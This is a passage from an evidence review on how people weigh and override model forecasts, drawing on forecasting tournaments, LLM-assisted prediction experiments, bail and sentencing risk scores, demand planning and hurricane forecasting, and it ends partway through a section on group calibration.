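| Control, on a different platform | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
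| Charts and adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Adding the model's forecast to the charts improved the mean score by only 0.012 standard deviations. The control group had the best mean and median, but it used a different platform, so it is hard to know why. People who saw the model's forecast beat the control group only near the top of the range. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who viewed the model's forecast scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for the control group. Scores were more spread out among people who saw the model's forecast than among those who saw only charts. Since the mean barely changed, the model probably made some of the poorer forecasts worse.

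Benjamin and colleagues included the adjustable model because Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people accept a model more readily when they can change its forecasts. Participants rarely adjusted the model, and this group did not do well on the questions with charts.

A typical participant could have learned something from the model's forecasts, which deserved more attention than they got. On 153 questions, ARIMA's forecasts were more accurate than the average human forecast, though slightly less accurate than the best formula for combining people's forecasts. The scores of a closely related model also had a correlation of only 0.3 with the crowd's, so the two tended to do well on different questions. But the statistical models made a few very bad forecasts, often because of faulty data, and someone who had seen one might reasonably have become wary.

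Showing people the model's forecasts may have helped the group as a whole. The combined forecasts of people who saw them had a Brier score 6% better than those of people who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The full system, which also merged human and model forecasts by formula, beat the best control method by about 10%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the human forecasts and how the system combined them.

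Training had a clearer effect. Some participants took a half-hour cartoon course on probability that also explained how the models worked and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. Afterwards, they were about half a standard deviation more accurate than people who had read popular articles about forecasting. The course also taught general forecasting, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from using the models better.

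### Who moved towards the model

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) used data from an earlier round of the competition to estimate how much weight people gave the model. The participants were unpaid volunteers. Some saw charts of past data, and others saw the same charts with ARIMA's forecast added.

Nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the model's forecast, so the researchers could not calculate the usual weight of advice. Instead, they used the forecasts of people who saw only charts to estimate what the others would have forecast without the model. Suppose the chart-only group gives an event 40% on average, the model gives it 80%, and people who see the model's forecast average 46%. Their average is 6 points above the chart-only group's, out of a 40-point gap between that group and the model, so the weight is 0.15.

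The average weight on the model's forecast was 0.14, lower than in most laboratory studies. The spread of the forecasts fits this estimate. If everyone moved 14% of the way towards the same number, the variance of their forecasts would fall by 26%. The variance was 0.052 among people who saw the model's forecast and 0.073 among those who did not, which is 29% lower.

Skilled forecasters gave the model more weight than less skilled ones did. The researchers measured skill on 126 separate questions that had no charts or model forecasts, so following the model could not have affected who counted as skilled. Both groups gave the model more weight when it supported their existing view, meaning that its forecast was more extreme than theirs in the direction they already leaned. The table shows weights calculated from the researchers' regression, with other factors held at their averages.

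| | Model did not support their view | Model supported their view |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled forecasters | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Less skilled forecasters | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Less skilled forecasters roughly doubled the weight they gave the model when it agreed with their leaning. This limits how much a model can help them, because they use it least when it might correct a mistake. Skilled forecasters were also better at noticing when the model was good. When the share of the chart-only group that the model beat was one standard deviation higher, skilled forecasters gave the model about 0.05 more weight. Less skilled forecasters gave it 0.015 more, which was not distinguishable from zero. People also trusted the model less after it performed poorly on earlier questions, as in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues.

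ARIMA uses only the past data, which everybody could see in the chart, so someone who had extended the line by eye had already used much of the model's information. The measured weight of 0.14 covers only what people did beyond that, which helps explain why it is so low even though Abeliuk and colleagues describe the model and the people as about equally accurate.

Abeliuk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people trusted the model more. Accuracy rose on questions where the model beat most people and fell on the others, and the harm was somewhat larger than the benefit. With a model this uneven, people would gain more from learning which questions to trust it on than from trusting it more across the board.

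Even experts can make a good forecast worse by adjusting it. *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm* quotes Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on forecasting, about a competition in which participants could see an algorithm's predictions. Tetlock would have come second by adopting them unchanged, but made many small corrections and finished about 35th. The algorithm combined other people's forecasts, so its predictions already reflected a good deal of human judgement.

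### Stated preferences and actual use

People's reluctance to use a model might come partly from a preference for human advice. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) tested this in two studies of geopolitical forecasting. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. One of the studies also offered advice that combined both sources, and people in that study preferred the combination for both subjects.

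These preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them, which depended on how far it was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022), an earlier study registration, reports that people revised their forecasts only about half the time, whichever source they were told the advice came from. All the advice actually came from the combined judgements of many people, and using it would have improved accuracy on average. When people could choose, they picked advice labelled as a combination more often, even when seeing advice reduced their possible bonus.

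Surveys asking people whether they trust AI forecasts may therefore predict which source they will consult, but not how much they will change their minds after seeing the forecast. These results differ somewhat from those of Logg and colleagues, who found that members of the public gave more weight to geopolitical advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The reason for the difference is unclear. In both sets of studies, though, people gave good advice too little weight, whatever its label.

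### An experiment with language-model assistants

ARIMA gives its users a line on a chart, while a language model can also suggest what to consider, explain its reasoning and respond to objections. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether this kind of help improves forecasts. On 21 November 2023, they asked people recruited online to forecast six quantities for the end of that year, and analysed the answers of 991 participants.

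The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chat assistants. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, without internet access. The researchers told one of these to act as a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It was to start from base rates (how often similar events had happened), weigh the evidence on both sides and give a range as well as a best estimate. They told the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to give forecasts. Participants had to send at least one message and could send more if they liked, up to an undisclosed limit of 25.

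Schoenegger and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between each forecast and the true value. To make the questions comparable, they trimmed extreme errors and divided the rest by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question. They also asked the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants, listed in the table as the careful and the overconfident assistant, for direct forecasts.

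| Question | Careful assistant's own forecast | Overconfident assistant's own forecast | Error in control group | Error with careful assistant | Error with overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
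| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers on a preprint server | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average of the six | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Compared with the control group, the careful assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. Both reductions were clear, but the difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. This was surprising, because the careful assistant's own forecast was closer to the truth on every question.

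Much of the surprising result comes from one question about Bitcoin's computing power, or hash rate. Few people know this enormous number, and some participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. Many in the control group and in the group with the careful assistant gave answers that were far too small. The median answer with the overconfident assistant was five orders of magnitude higher and much nearer the truth.

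Without the Bitcoin question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Both assistants beat the control with or without this question, but the difference between them is statistically significant only without it. The researchers chose to exclude the question after seeing the data.

### Why the overconfident assistant helped

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder, even when its forecasts were poor. A simpler explanation is that many participants had little idea of the size of the right answer. Someone who doesn't know whether the number of commercial flights is in the thousands or the millions can learn a lot from a figure that is 46% too high, though the same figure would worsen the forecast of someone who already knew the answer to within 10%.

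The medians support this explanation. The researchers used each group's median to see how the assistants affected the crowd's forecast, since a few extreme answers hardly change a median. The next table leaves out the Bitcoin question.

| Measure of error | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over individuals | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Based on group medians | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

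Forecasters who used the overconfident assistant had a smaller average error than the control group, but their error based on medians was almost twice as large. The assistant seems to have prevented many very large errors while making reasonable forecasts less accurate. An organisation that combines many people's forecasts could therefore be worse off if they all consult the same poor model, even if most of the very large errors disappear.

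The experiment can't show whether either assistant was better than no assistant, because the control group also had a chatbot. The researchers included it so that all participants would spend some time engaging with the questions. They think an advanced assistant is unlikely to make people less accurate than having none, but they did not test this. The control assistant was a weaker model and also refused to forecast, so some of the gain may come simply from having a model that gives a number.

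Participants also didn't record a forecast before using the assistant, so their weight of advice can't be calculated. They forecast quantities instead of probabilities, so the results don't show whether they became better calibrated.

Skilled and less skilled participants gained equally, unlike in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where mainly skilled forecasters benefited. But the measure of skill here was crude, relying on three short questions, such as whether petrol would cost more than $4 in the United States by the end of the year. The forecasting questions may also explain the difference. People who don't know the right order of magnitude need little skill to benefit from a rough figure, but deciding when a statistical model has got a trend wrong takes more judgement.

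### A pilot study of how people work with a model

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied how people used a language model when forecasting. Participants in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three, but each person gave their own probabilities. Each team received ten of 30 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The main analysis covers 77 people: 35 had no model, and 42 had Llama 3.1, Qwen3, GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro.

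Ming sorted the people who had a model into three groups by how they used it. Most adopted the model's answer with little thought of their own. Some used the model to check a guess they had already made. Others reasoned back and forth with it, typically asking what could upset the expected outcome while relying on the model for data.

| Source of forecast | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |
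| People who reasoned with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o or Gemini 3 Pro alone | | 0.046 |
| Average of the four models alone | | 0.055 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who checked a guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The nine people who reasoned with the model did better than any of the models alone and almost as well as the market. The nine who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Ming attributes this to the model strengthening their first idea instead of challenging it. Less skilled forecasters used ARIMA in a similar way.

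People who reasoned with the model also scored higher on tests of curiosity, willingness to admit error and ability to see other points of view. Intelligence predicted accuracy among people working alone, but not in the whole group that had a model.

This is a small pilot, and Ming presents it as preparation for a larger study. Two of the styles had only nine people each. Ming identified the styles afterwards instead of assigning them, so the people who reasoned with the model might have done well anyway. Team members also shared a discussion and a set of questions, so nine people provide less evidence than nine independent cases would. The 42 people with a model had an average Brier score of about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of those without one, and the large differences appear only when people are sorted by style.

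Some of the figures are also odd. People who adopted the model's answers should have scored about the same as the models, but their Brier score was almost twice as high. The scores within each style are also surprisingly similar, given that each person forecast only ten questions. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times can expect a score of 0.16, but luck will typically move it up or down by about 0.08. The reported margin of error for the 35 people without a model implies that their scores typically varied by only about 0.01. Ming notes the low variation as a limitation but does not explain it.

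Another weakness of the market comparison is that Polymarket's prices were public, so a participant could have matched the best group by looking them up, without reasoning with a model. It is plausible that people do better when they use a model to question their own view, but this study only gives a reason to test that idea.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Most of the evidence above involves models that forecast no better than a good crowd of people, and often worse. Schoenegger and colleagues mention an earlier tournament in which the original GPT-4 did not clearly beat giving every outcome the same probability. AI forecasters have improved a lot since then.

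The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots (AI systems that forecast without human help). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) gives the professionals' lead in each comparison so far, on a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
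| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The best individuals may still have an edge, since professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually. But they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

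The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, similarly found that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions that people and AI systems answered. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

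Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the benchmark result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest too. One objection is that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from sports or climate records, unlike the unusual political situations that Good Judgment's clients ask about. Another is that the AI systems may be copying prices from prediction markets. The tie on Metaculus makes it hard to attribute the progress to copying, but copying would still matter to people using the forecast, because someone who has already seen the market price learns nothing from a system that repeats it, however accurate it is.

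These results also apply only to the best systems. In the summer comparison, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. The leading systems do more than answer a single prompt. Cassi, which topped the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a quick probability may get a much less accurate forecast.

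### What stronger models change for their users

As models improve, most people lose more accuracy by ignoring them. Ming's scores give a rough illustration. Suppose a person has a Brier score of 0.147, a model has a score of 0.046, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Suppose also that the person always moves the same share of the way towards the model's forecast.

| Weight on the model | Brier score of the final forecast |
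|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 |
| 0.14, as with ARIMA | 0.120 |
| 0.37, the laboratory average | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.046 |

The ideal weight on the model's forecast in this example is about 0.96, but it improves the score by less than 0.001 compared with using the model's forecast alone. Giving the model a weight of only 0.14 was perhaps a small mistake when the model was ARIMA and the forecaster could see the same chart, but it loses most of the possible benefit when the model is this much better than its user.

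A professional who is as accurate as the best AI systems has less to gain from the systems' forecasts. If the professional's errors and a system's have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two forecasts reduces the typical error by 13%. If the correlation is 0.9, which is possible when both read the same news and look at the same markets, averaging reduces the error by less than 3%.

Schoenegger and colleagues warned that human involvement in forecasting might be valuable only temporarily, as it was in chess. By their account, people were stronger than chess programs until about 1994, could still contribute usefully for the next ten years, and were much weaker after 2004. The tie on Metaculus suggests that forecasting is now somewhere in the middle period, at least for professionals.

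Recent AI systems can also join group discussions. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) compared forecasts by groups of sports fans with or without AI agents in their conversation. The groups with agents predicted winning teams more accurately than betting odds implied. They also did better than the groups without agents, but this difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). Both kinds of group did worse than the odds implied when predicting whether a score would be above or below a given figure. More than 80% of participants thought the agents had improved their group's forecasts, a much more confident judgement than the results support. The participants were fans with no record of forecasting skill, so the results may not apply to professionals, who have less to learn from an AI system and may be better at spotting its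 mistakes.

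## Judges, planners and weather forecasters who may override a model

Tournament forecasters aim only to be accurate, while judges, stock planners and weather forecasters often have other aims too, and other people suffer the consequences of their mistakes. They may also know things the model doesn't, for example that a shop is about to run a promotion. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who use an algorithm, points out that experiments with online workers often fail to capture this kind of knowledge.

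Judges, planners and weather forecasters may receive a forecast or recommendation from a model and can override it. The case for letting them do so depends largely on whether their overrides improve on the model. This can be hard to measure, because the decision sometimes determines which outcomes can be observed.

### Bail judges and the selection problem

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. Many judges first see a risk score that predicts misconduct, defined as a missed court date or a new arrest. Researchers can observe misconduct only among released defendants.

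Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. Following the risk score would have meant releasing a slightly different 80. The judge released 70 of these, and 7 of them committed misconduct. The judge detained the other ten, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. Because of these missing outcomes, known as the selection problem, the misconduct rate under the score could be anything from 7 in 80 (9%) to 17 in 80 (21%), which might be better or worse than the judge's.

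*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes. It studies 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 using facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended detention for about 16% of them. Judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12% of the rest.

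The method relies on the judges' rota, which assigns cases almost at random, so all judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how such defendants behave when hardly any are in jail. Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for a range of score cut-offs so they could compare each judge with the score at the same release rate. This kept lenient judges from looking inaccurate just because they released more people.

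| Release rule | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83% | 15.9% |
| The tool's recommendations | Just over 80% | 13.8% |
| Release everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

The judges' departures from the score raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with following the score at the same release rates. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. At a release rate of about 80%, the score beats random release by only about one point, so a judge can do worse than random release without doing much worse than the score.

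These results depend on extending the line correctly. But at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome beyond that. Without the near-random assignment of cases, the data would fit any share of underperforming judges from 0 to 98%. The differences between judges also persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between their performance in the first and second halves of their cases, after correction for noise.

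Some judges may care more about preventing violent crime than about missed court dates, but weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society hardly changed the result, and 91% of judges still did worse than the score.

### A risk score at sentencing

The city's bail law gives judges a single aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Sentencing judges can also consider how much punishment a person deserves, so they may have good reasons to depart from an accurate prediction.

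Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation against jail or prison. These offenders were nearly alike, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the tool, although they followed fewer than half of its recommendations to keep someone out of jail.

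Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for a risk score with those who were not, before and after the change. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less.

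Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A judge who spares a 20-year-old may accept the tool's prediction but reject its recommendation, so low compliance doesn't show that judges distrust the prediction. In the journal version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

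Judges also had limited accuracy to gain from following a model. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though it could still sort many defendants by risk.

### Planners who adjust demand forecasts

Companies that forecast demand largely avoid the selection problem, because they see the sales whichever forecast they used. Researchers can therefore compare a planner's adjusted forecast with the statistical one for the same product.

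Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed the planners and sat in on meetings. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their statistical forecasts. The food company adjusted 91%, while the retailer, whose four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, adjusted about 8%.

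At the three companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Downward adjustments were much more useful than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that a ban on upward adjustments would have increased the improvement to more than 20 points.

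The choice of measure may exaggerate that figure. If a product sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is off by 200%, but a forecast of zero is off by only 100%. Forecasts that are too high can therefore raise the average percentage error more than forecasts that are too low. The advantage of downward adjustments also appears in one company's median errors, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, so the measure probably doesn't explain all of it.

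*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Again, upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, and large downward ones were especially useful.

### Why small changes mostly add noise

The value of an adjustment depends on its size and on how closely it matches the correction that the forecast needed. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, set out the arithmetic. Let e be the typical size of the model's error, a the typical size of the planner's change, and r the correlation between the change and the correction needed. If neither the errors nor the changes lean in one direction, the average squared error after the changes is

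e² + a² − 2rea

The changes always add a² to the squared error, even when they have no basis. They remove 2rea only to the extent that they tend to go in the right direction. Accuracy therefore improves only if r is greater than a/(2e). The table shows the results for a model that is typically off by 100 units.

| Typical change | Correlation with the correction needed | Typical error afterwards |
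|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100.5 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 97.5 |
| 80 | 0 | 128 |
| 80 | 0.3 | 108 |
| 80 | 0.7 | 72 |

Small changes to a model's forecast can't affect its accuracy much. Fildes and Goodwin saw planners make many tiny adjustments, apparently to show that they were doing their job, and invent explanations for random movements in a sales chart. Such changes are almost uncorrelated with the correction needed, so they only add noise. In laboratory experiments, people also wanted some say over a forecast, even when they could barely change it.

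Large changes are riskier than small ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a change of 10 units helps but a change of 80 units does harm. The planners' large changes probably helped because the planners made them mainly when they had good information, such as news of a promotion. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a large change takes courage, since senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Telling planners to make bigger changes would therefore probably make their forecasts worse.

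### Merchants and a stocking tool

Two field experiments directly measured profit, the main reason accuracy matters to a business. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* reports one at a car-parts retailer. A software tool had flagged 4,397 products for removal from stores, and merchants could keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining ones.

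In the later experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, an algorithm set the stock level for each store in a spare parts chain, and merchants could adjust only the demand forecast that went into it. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that allowing these adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

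This contrast suggests that people may do better when they supply information and leave the final calculation to the algorithm. But the experiments also differed in other ways. In the earlier one, every product was a candidate for removal, so merchants could override the tool only by keeping a product it classified as unprofitable.

In the later experiment, most of the benefit came from a few products. The 10% of products with the highest margins accounted for 66% of the net gain in profit, and the top 20% for 97%. Adjustments reduced profits on some low-margin products. Their effect on forecast accuracy was also uneven, as these average squared errors show.

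| Type of product | Merchants could not adjust | Merchants could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The increase for low-margin products could be due to chance. Merchants improved forecasts the most for growing products, which made up only 3% of the total, perhaps because an algorithm has little sales history to learn from when a product is new. Among established products, merchants adjusted about 80% of forecasts whether the margin was high or low, so they did not focus on the products where adjusting helped.

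Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where algorithms set most prices, and found that managers' overrides can reduce profits. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report in *Believing in Analytics* that managers at the fashion company Zara followed a pricing tool more closely after two interventions by the company, and that revenue rose.

### Weather forecasters and AI guidance

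Weather forecasters, who are unusually well calibrated about rain, have worked with computer models for decades. Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined about twenty years of US Weather Prediction Center forecasts, ending in the early 2010s. For rainfall of at least an inch in the next day, the forecasters improved on two leading American models by 20 to 40%.

Those models were used singly and in raw form, so they were easier to beat than the best guidance available. Forecasters can also use statistical corrections of model output and average the corrected forecasts from several models. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that such averages had done particularly well against human forecasters in contests. A forecaster can therefore improve on each model without improving on their average.

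AI models have since made it harder for people to outperform models, most clearly in forecasts of a hurricane's path. In its report on the 2025 Atlantic season, the US National Hurricane Center found that its official track forecasts were more accurate than its own average over the previous five years and better than those of most models. The exception was Google DeepMind's AI model, which did slightly better at short range. NOAA, the centre's parent agency, reports that the official track forecast for Hurricane Melissa that October beat nearly every model but at best matched DeepMind's.

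DeepMind's model and the European weather centre's AI model both had smaller track errors than the official forecast in 2025, across the Atlantic and Pacific combined, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). DeepMind's model did better than the official forecast again in the 2026 season up to 6 September (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026).

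The official forecasters can consult the models before they issue a forecast, and on average their track forecasts would have been more accurate if they had adopted DeepMind's unchanged. They could not have been sure of this during the 2025 season, before they had a full year of results. A lead over one season could also be luck, because a season has few storms and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way. Luck is a less plausible explanation now that the lead has lasted into a second season.

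People still seem to improve forecasts of how strong a storm will become. In 2025 the official forecasts were better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm strengthens suddenly, although these events also caused many of the season's largest errors. The European AI model showed essentially no skill at forecasting intensity, although its forecasts of storms' paths were excellent. A forecaster who trusted it as much for intensity as for path would have made poor intensity forecasts, so forecasters need a separate record of each model's accuracy for each quantity.

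### Information, feedback and incentives

An override can improve a forecast if the person knows something relevant that the model doesn't. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who probably did worse than the risk score (low-skill judges) with the rest (high-skill judges). Both groups overrode the score about equally often and for similar defendants. The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the information available to the score. High-skill judges did better than the algorithm's version of their decisions, while low-skill judges did worse than its version of theirs. This suggests that high-skill judges gained from information outside the score, while low-skill judges' use of such information added noise.

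A survey gives some idea of what that information was. High-skill judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while low-skill judges placed more on demographic factors such as race. Low-skill judges were also more easily swayed by recent events. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had allegedly committed a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct. Angelova and colleagues consider this evidence suggestive, but it matches the pattern among planners. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. Goodwin and Fildes note that a large error in the previous forecast, for example, can prompt an adjustment.

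People can learn which of their reasons for overriding a model are good only if they find out how their overrides turned out. Judges face the same selection problem as researchers, because they may hear about it when someone they released proves dangerous but never learn that someone they detained was harmless. Planners do see the sales figures, but they often don't record why they changed a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69% of the companies they surveyed claimed to record these reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Companies with past data can also use statistics to correct for bias in planners' adjusted forecasts, which Fildes and colleagues found improved them.

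People who can override a model don't necessarily do so where it performs worst. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Incentives can also move a forecast away from what someone believes. In the 2007 study, upward adjustments by the retailer's planners raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. They were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage rather than how much customers would probably buy. Their numbers may have been reasonable for that purpose, but the planners called them forecasts, so colleagues could easily have misread them.

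Judges face a similar pressure. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Judges therefore seem to have responded to more than the risk information, and Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. When judges follow a model for this reason, their compliance is a poor measure of how accurate they think it is.

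## Discussion between people and its effect on calibration

People often discuss a question with colleagues before answering, whether or not they have a model's forecast. Discussion can make their answers more accurate, raise their confidence, or bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. Most experiments on groups measure only one or two of these effects, so a study that reports a benefit from discussion may not have measured calibration.

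### Accuracy, confidence and the match between them

Suppose a team answers many yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence. The table shows its results before a discussion and two possible results afterwards. The Brier scores compare the team's confidence in its chosen answers with whether those answers were right.

| | Correct answers | Confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
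| Before discussion | 60% | 66% | 6 points | 0.244 |
| After, with confidence up 12 points | 65% | 78% | 13 points | 0.244 |
| After, with confidence up 5 points | 65% | 71% | 6 points | 0.231 |

In the second row, accuracy rises by 5 points and confidence by 12, so calibration gets worse. The added overconfidence cancels the entire benefit of the extra correct answers. A discussion could also improve calibration without improving accuracy, for example if it led the team to lower its confidence from 66% to 60%.

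### Groups that become too sure

Sniezek and Henry found in 1989 that groups gave more accurate estimates than individuals, but also narrower ranges around them. Collins explains in *Group deliberation* that groups were therefore about as overconfident in their ranges as individuals were. Participants also overrated their groups, with 98% believing that their group's judgements were in the more accurate half.

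Pairs can also gain confidence that their accuracy doesn't justify. In *Confidence in Dyadic Decision Making* (2015), people took a test alone and then a matched version with a partner. Pairs of unconfident people became much more confident than they had been alone, mixed pairs became somewhat more confident, and pairs of confident people did not change. All three kinds of pair got only about 55% of answers right.

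Combining people's ranges by a fixed rule can instead reduce overconfidence, as Park and Budescu (2023) found when they tested several simple rules in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. One possible rule is to take the lowest of the low figures and the highest of the high ones. Suppose four people each give a range they are 90% sure of, but each range contains the truth only half the time. If their misses are unrelated, at least one of the four ranges contains the truth 94% of the time, and so does the combined range, because it covers all four. The benefit is smaller when people share a misconception, and with many people the combined range may become too wide to be useful.

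### Pairs who share their confidence

Sharing confidence can also make a pair more accurate than either partner alone. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two very brief displays of striped patches. One display contained a patch with slightly more contrast than the others, and each person chose which display had that patch. When partners disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer.

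The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how sharply their answers improved as the difference in contrast grew. They then compared several theories of what partners tell each other. If partners share only how sure they are each time, and use that information as well as possible, the pair's sensitivity is

s_pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

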